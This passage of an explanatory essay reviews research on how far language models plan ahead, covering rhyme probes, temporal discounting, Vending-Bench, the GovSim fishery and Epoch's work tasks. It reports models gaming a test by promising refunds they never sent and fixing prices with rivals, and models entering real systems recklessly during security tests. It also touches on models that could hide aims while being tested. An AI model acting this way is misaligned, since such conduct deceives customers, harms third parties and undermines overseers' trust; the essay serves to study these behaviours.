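Other models can produce similar text without planning, so a reader can't tell from a finished poem whether the model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Jatin Nainani and colleagues, 2025) applied strict tests to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model improvised its rhymes, and in programming tasks it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

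A milder form of preparation is to do work at one token only because it will help with later ones. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine looked for this in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) and found little sign of it in a small model, where the work that helped with the present token mostly happened to help with later ones as well. Larger models seemed to do more work specifically for later tokens.

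Interventions like these change one part of the decision process while leaving the situation alone, which the neighbour in the grain example could not do. But so far they have revealed only plans that extend over a few moves or one line of verse. A week-long plan is more likely to exist in the text a model writes for itself, such as its reasoning and notes. People can read that text, but the model may not follow the plan it writes down, or may follow one it never wrote down.

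*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model that had to answer without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). The model could probably complete half of the tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that this figure would be about 7 minutes by 2028. The result shows how much a model can compute internally, but not how many steps ahead it plans.

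### Whether language models prefer sooner rewards

Researchers have also asked language models the questions economists ask people, such as whether they would take $100 today or $120 in a year, and the answers vary a good deal. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024) that GPT-4 discounted later rewards considerably more than people do. It appeared more patient when they asked in German or Mandarin, languages that often use the present tense for future events.

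Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used many such choices to estimate what language models value. GPT-4o's choices about money closely fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve, the pattern that can lead a person to buy a gym membership and never use it. Larger models' choices fitted the curve better than smaller models' choices did.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Ali Mazyaki and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that emphasised the present with prompts that emphasised the future. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later rewards more often when the prompt emphasised the future.

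These answers are doubtful evidence of a discount factor. The model neither receives the $100 nor waits a year for the $120, and unlike a person asked the same question, it has no use for money. It may be imitating what people write about such choices, or giving the answer it has learned that people approve of.

Models' stated choices also may not reliably predict how they act. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose actions in related situations. The chosen actions often didn't match the stated values. The models didn't carry out these actions, so the gap between their answers and their real conduct could be larger or smaller. To test patience directly, a researcher could ask a model to choose between $100 now and $120 later, then put it in charge of a simulated shop and see whether it accepts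 investments with the same return and delay.

### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. In the original version, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Each job is simple, but a full run can involve more than 20 million tokens.

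Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they had not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. More often, the models seem to have made an ordinary mistake, drawn a wrong conclusion from it and then built on that conclusion. This is much what one would expect from Liao's argument when nothing corrects an error.

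Later models rarely fail this way. Vending-Bench 2 scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year, again starting from $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Both could keep the business running, but they earned far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

A model may make a profit over a year without planning that far ahead. Sales figures arrive every day and orders arrive within a few days, so a manager could do quite well by looking a week ahead, restocking whatever is running low and cutting prices on whatever isn't selling.

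Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, also raised its profits by questionable means. According to Andon Labs, it promised refunds that it did not send, and in a version with competitors it arranged for all of them to raise their prices. A real shop that did this might lose customers or end up in court, but the simulation stopped scoring after a year. The model may have been maximising what the test measured, and some of its messages suggest that it had identified its setting as a simulation.

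People can interfere with a model's plan when it runs a real shop. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model gave so many discounts that it lost money. After an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers worked for Anthropic, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. The model could identify and describe a better policy, but it did not keep to it when customers asked for discounts.

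### Sharing a simulated lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues used a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can preserve a common resource. In one scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes, but the fishery collapses if less than 5 tonnes is left. The five can each catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, the same fair share as in the Intergenerational Goods Game.

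Of the 15 models tested, all but the most capable usually destroyed the resource within 12 months, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication helped the models preserve the resource, as it does groups of people.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. Models that did badly on separate questions about the effects of their catch also did badly in the simulation. Results improved when the researchers reminded each agent what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount. They presented this as a form of moral reasoning, but the reminder also told the agents what the sustainable amount was. An agent that wanted to preserve the fish but got the arithmetic wrong would have benefited just as much.

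A replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues (2025) supports this reading. Large models could preserve the resource with or without the reminder, while smaller ones failed without it. When large and small models shared a resource, the more capable ones could lead the others to use it more sustainably.

But better reasoning does not always help the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models contribute to a common fund and choose whether to join a system of rewards and punishments. Some older models cooperated consistently, but models built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often contributed little. Small models in GovSim seem to fail because of poor foresight, while the reasoning models' failures look more like the problem of the common field.

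In most of these games, the players are copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. That may make cooperation easier than it would be among different models working for rival firms. It also means that all the copies can make the same arithmetic error at once and ruin the lake.

### Stopping at the first attempt

An agent can also fall short because it stops looking for something better. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

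Models may rely on a first attempt because they plan shallowly, or because they can't tell when a second attempt is better. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that fault could try ten approaches and still submit the first. Training may also contribute if it rewards models for completing a task but not for looking for a better approach. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model several finished attempts to choose from. If it reliably picks the best one, its problem is stopping too soon.

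### When a model pursues its task recklessly

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

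This conduct is consistent with a short planning horizon, since an agent that looked only as far as the end of its task would not consider what happened to anyone afterwards. It is also consistent with an agent that foresaw the harm but gave it no weight, or with one that really believed it was in a simulation and so would have seen no harm, however far ahead it looked or however much it cared.

The explanations can also combine. An agent that cares only about its task has little reason to check whether a system is real, so misplaced aims could lead to a mistaken view of the situation. Asking the model afterwards is of limited help, because a model that can describe the harm correctly had the knowledge to foresee it but may not have used that knowledge while working. It would then resemble the patient household that does not look ahead.

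Repeating the situation with one thing changed would give better evidence. If a model stops when it has clear proof that a system is real, a mistaken belief was probably the main cause. If it carries on but becomes careful when the harm would interrupt its own task, it can evidently look ahead and is choosing which consequences to consider. The explanations also call for different remedies. Training a model to plan further ahead would help if it had failed to foresee the harm, but could make an agent with misplaced aims more dangerous.

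### Skill without long-range competence

Some people who worry about AI think it is lucky that AI systems have acquired many human-like skills without also becoming good at long-range strategy. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that a machine with such skills would also be good at strategy, and such a machine might already be making plans against its makers.

The results on judgement fit this view. Models do best where a program can check the answer, and worse at designing tests or deciding which findings matter. Some also argue that people and models complete long tasks in different ways. A model's measured horizon grows because it can quickly do work that would take a person longer and longer, whereas a person can pursue a project for decades and manage her memories of it along the way. Others reply that models with room for much more text may be able to manage such projects without any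 new method, since several years of a person's reading and thinking would amount to only tens of millions of tokens.

The view is less secure as a claim about what models could do. Few tests require an agent to give up something now for a much later benefit, and those that run for a simulated year usually provide feedback every day. Models have also improved quickly at almost everything METR can measure, including tasks that depend on judgement. Finally, a model with aims beyond a test might behave the same way during the test as a model without them.

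Small changes to a simulated business would make it a more informative test of how far ahead a model plans. Suppose the model can buy a machine for $600 that adds $100 to its profit in every remaining month, and only the balance at the end of the year counts. Buying the machine is profitable only if more than six months remain.

| Manager | Offer with 11 months left | Offer with 4 months left | Same late offer, after the test is extended by a year |
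|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to the end of the test | Buys | Declines | Buys |
| Looks three months ahead | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Follows the rule "always invest" | Buys | Buys | Buys |

A model that behaved like the planner would have passed a test of planning over months, but only with figures that make the calculation easy. To count against the view that AI lacks long-range competence, a model would have to do the same when nobody points out the investment, when rivals respond to its plans, and when the danger it must prepare for is unlike those in its training. It would also have to beat an equally skilled agent that plans only a few weeks ahead, to show that the longer plan helped.

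Evidence from real work would be even more convincing. An AI system could choose a research programme, record what it expects to find after three months and after a year, and say what would make it change course. If such programmes regularly did better than those chosen by experienced people, the view would be wrong for plans of about a year. It could still be right for plans of fifty years, which nobody could test quickly in either AI systems or people.
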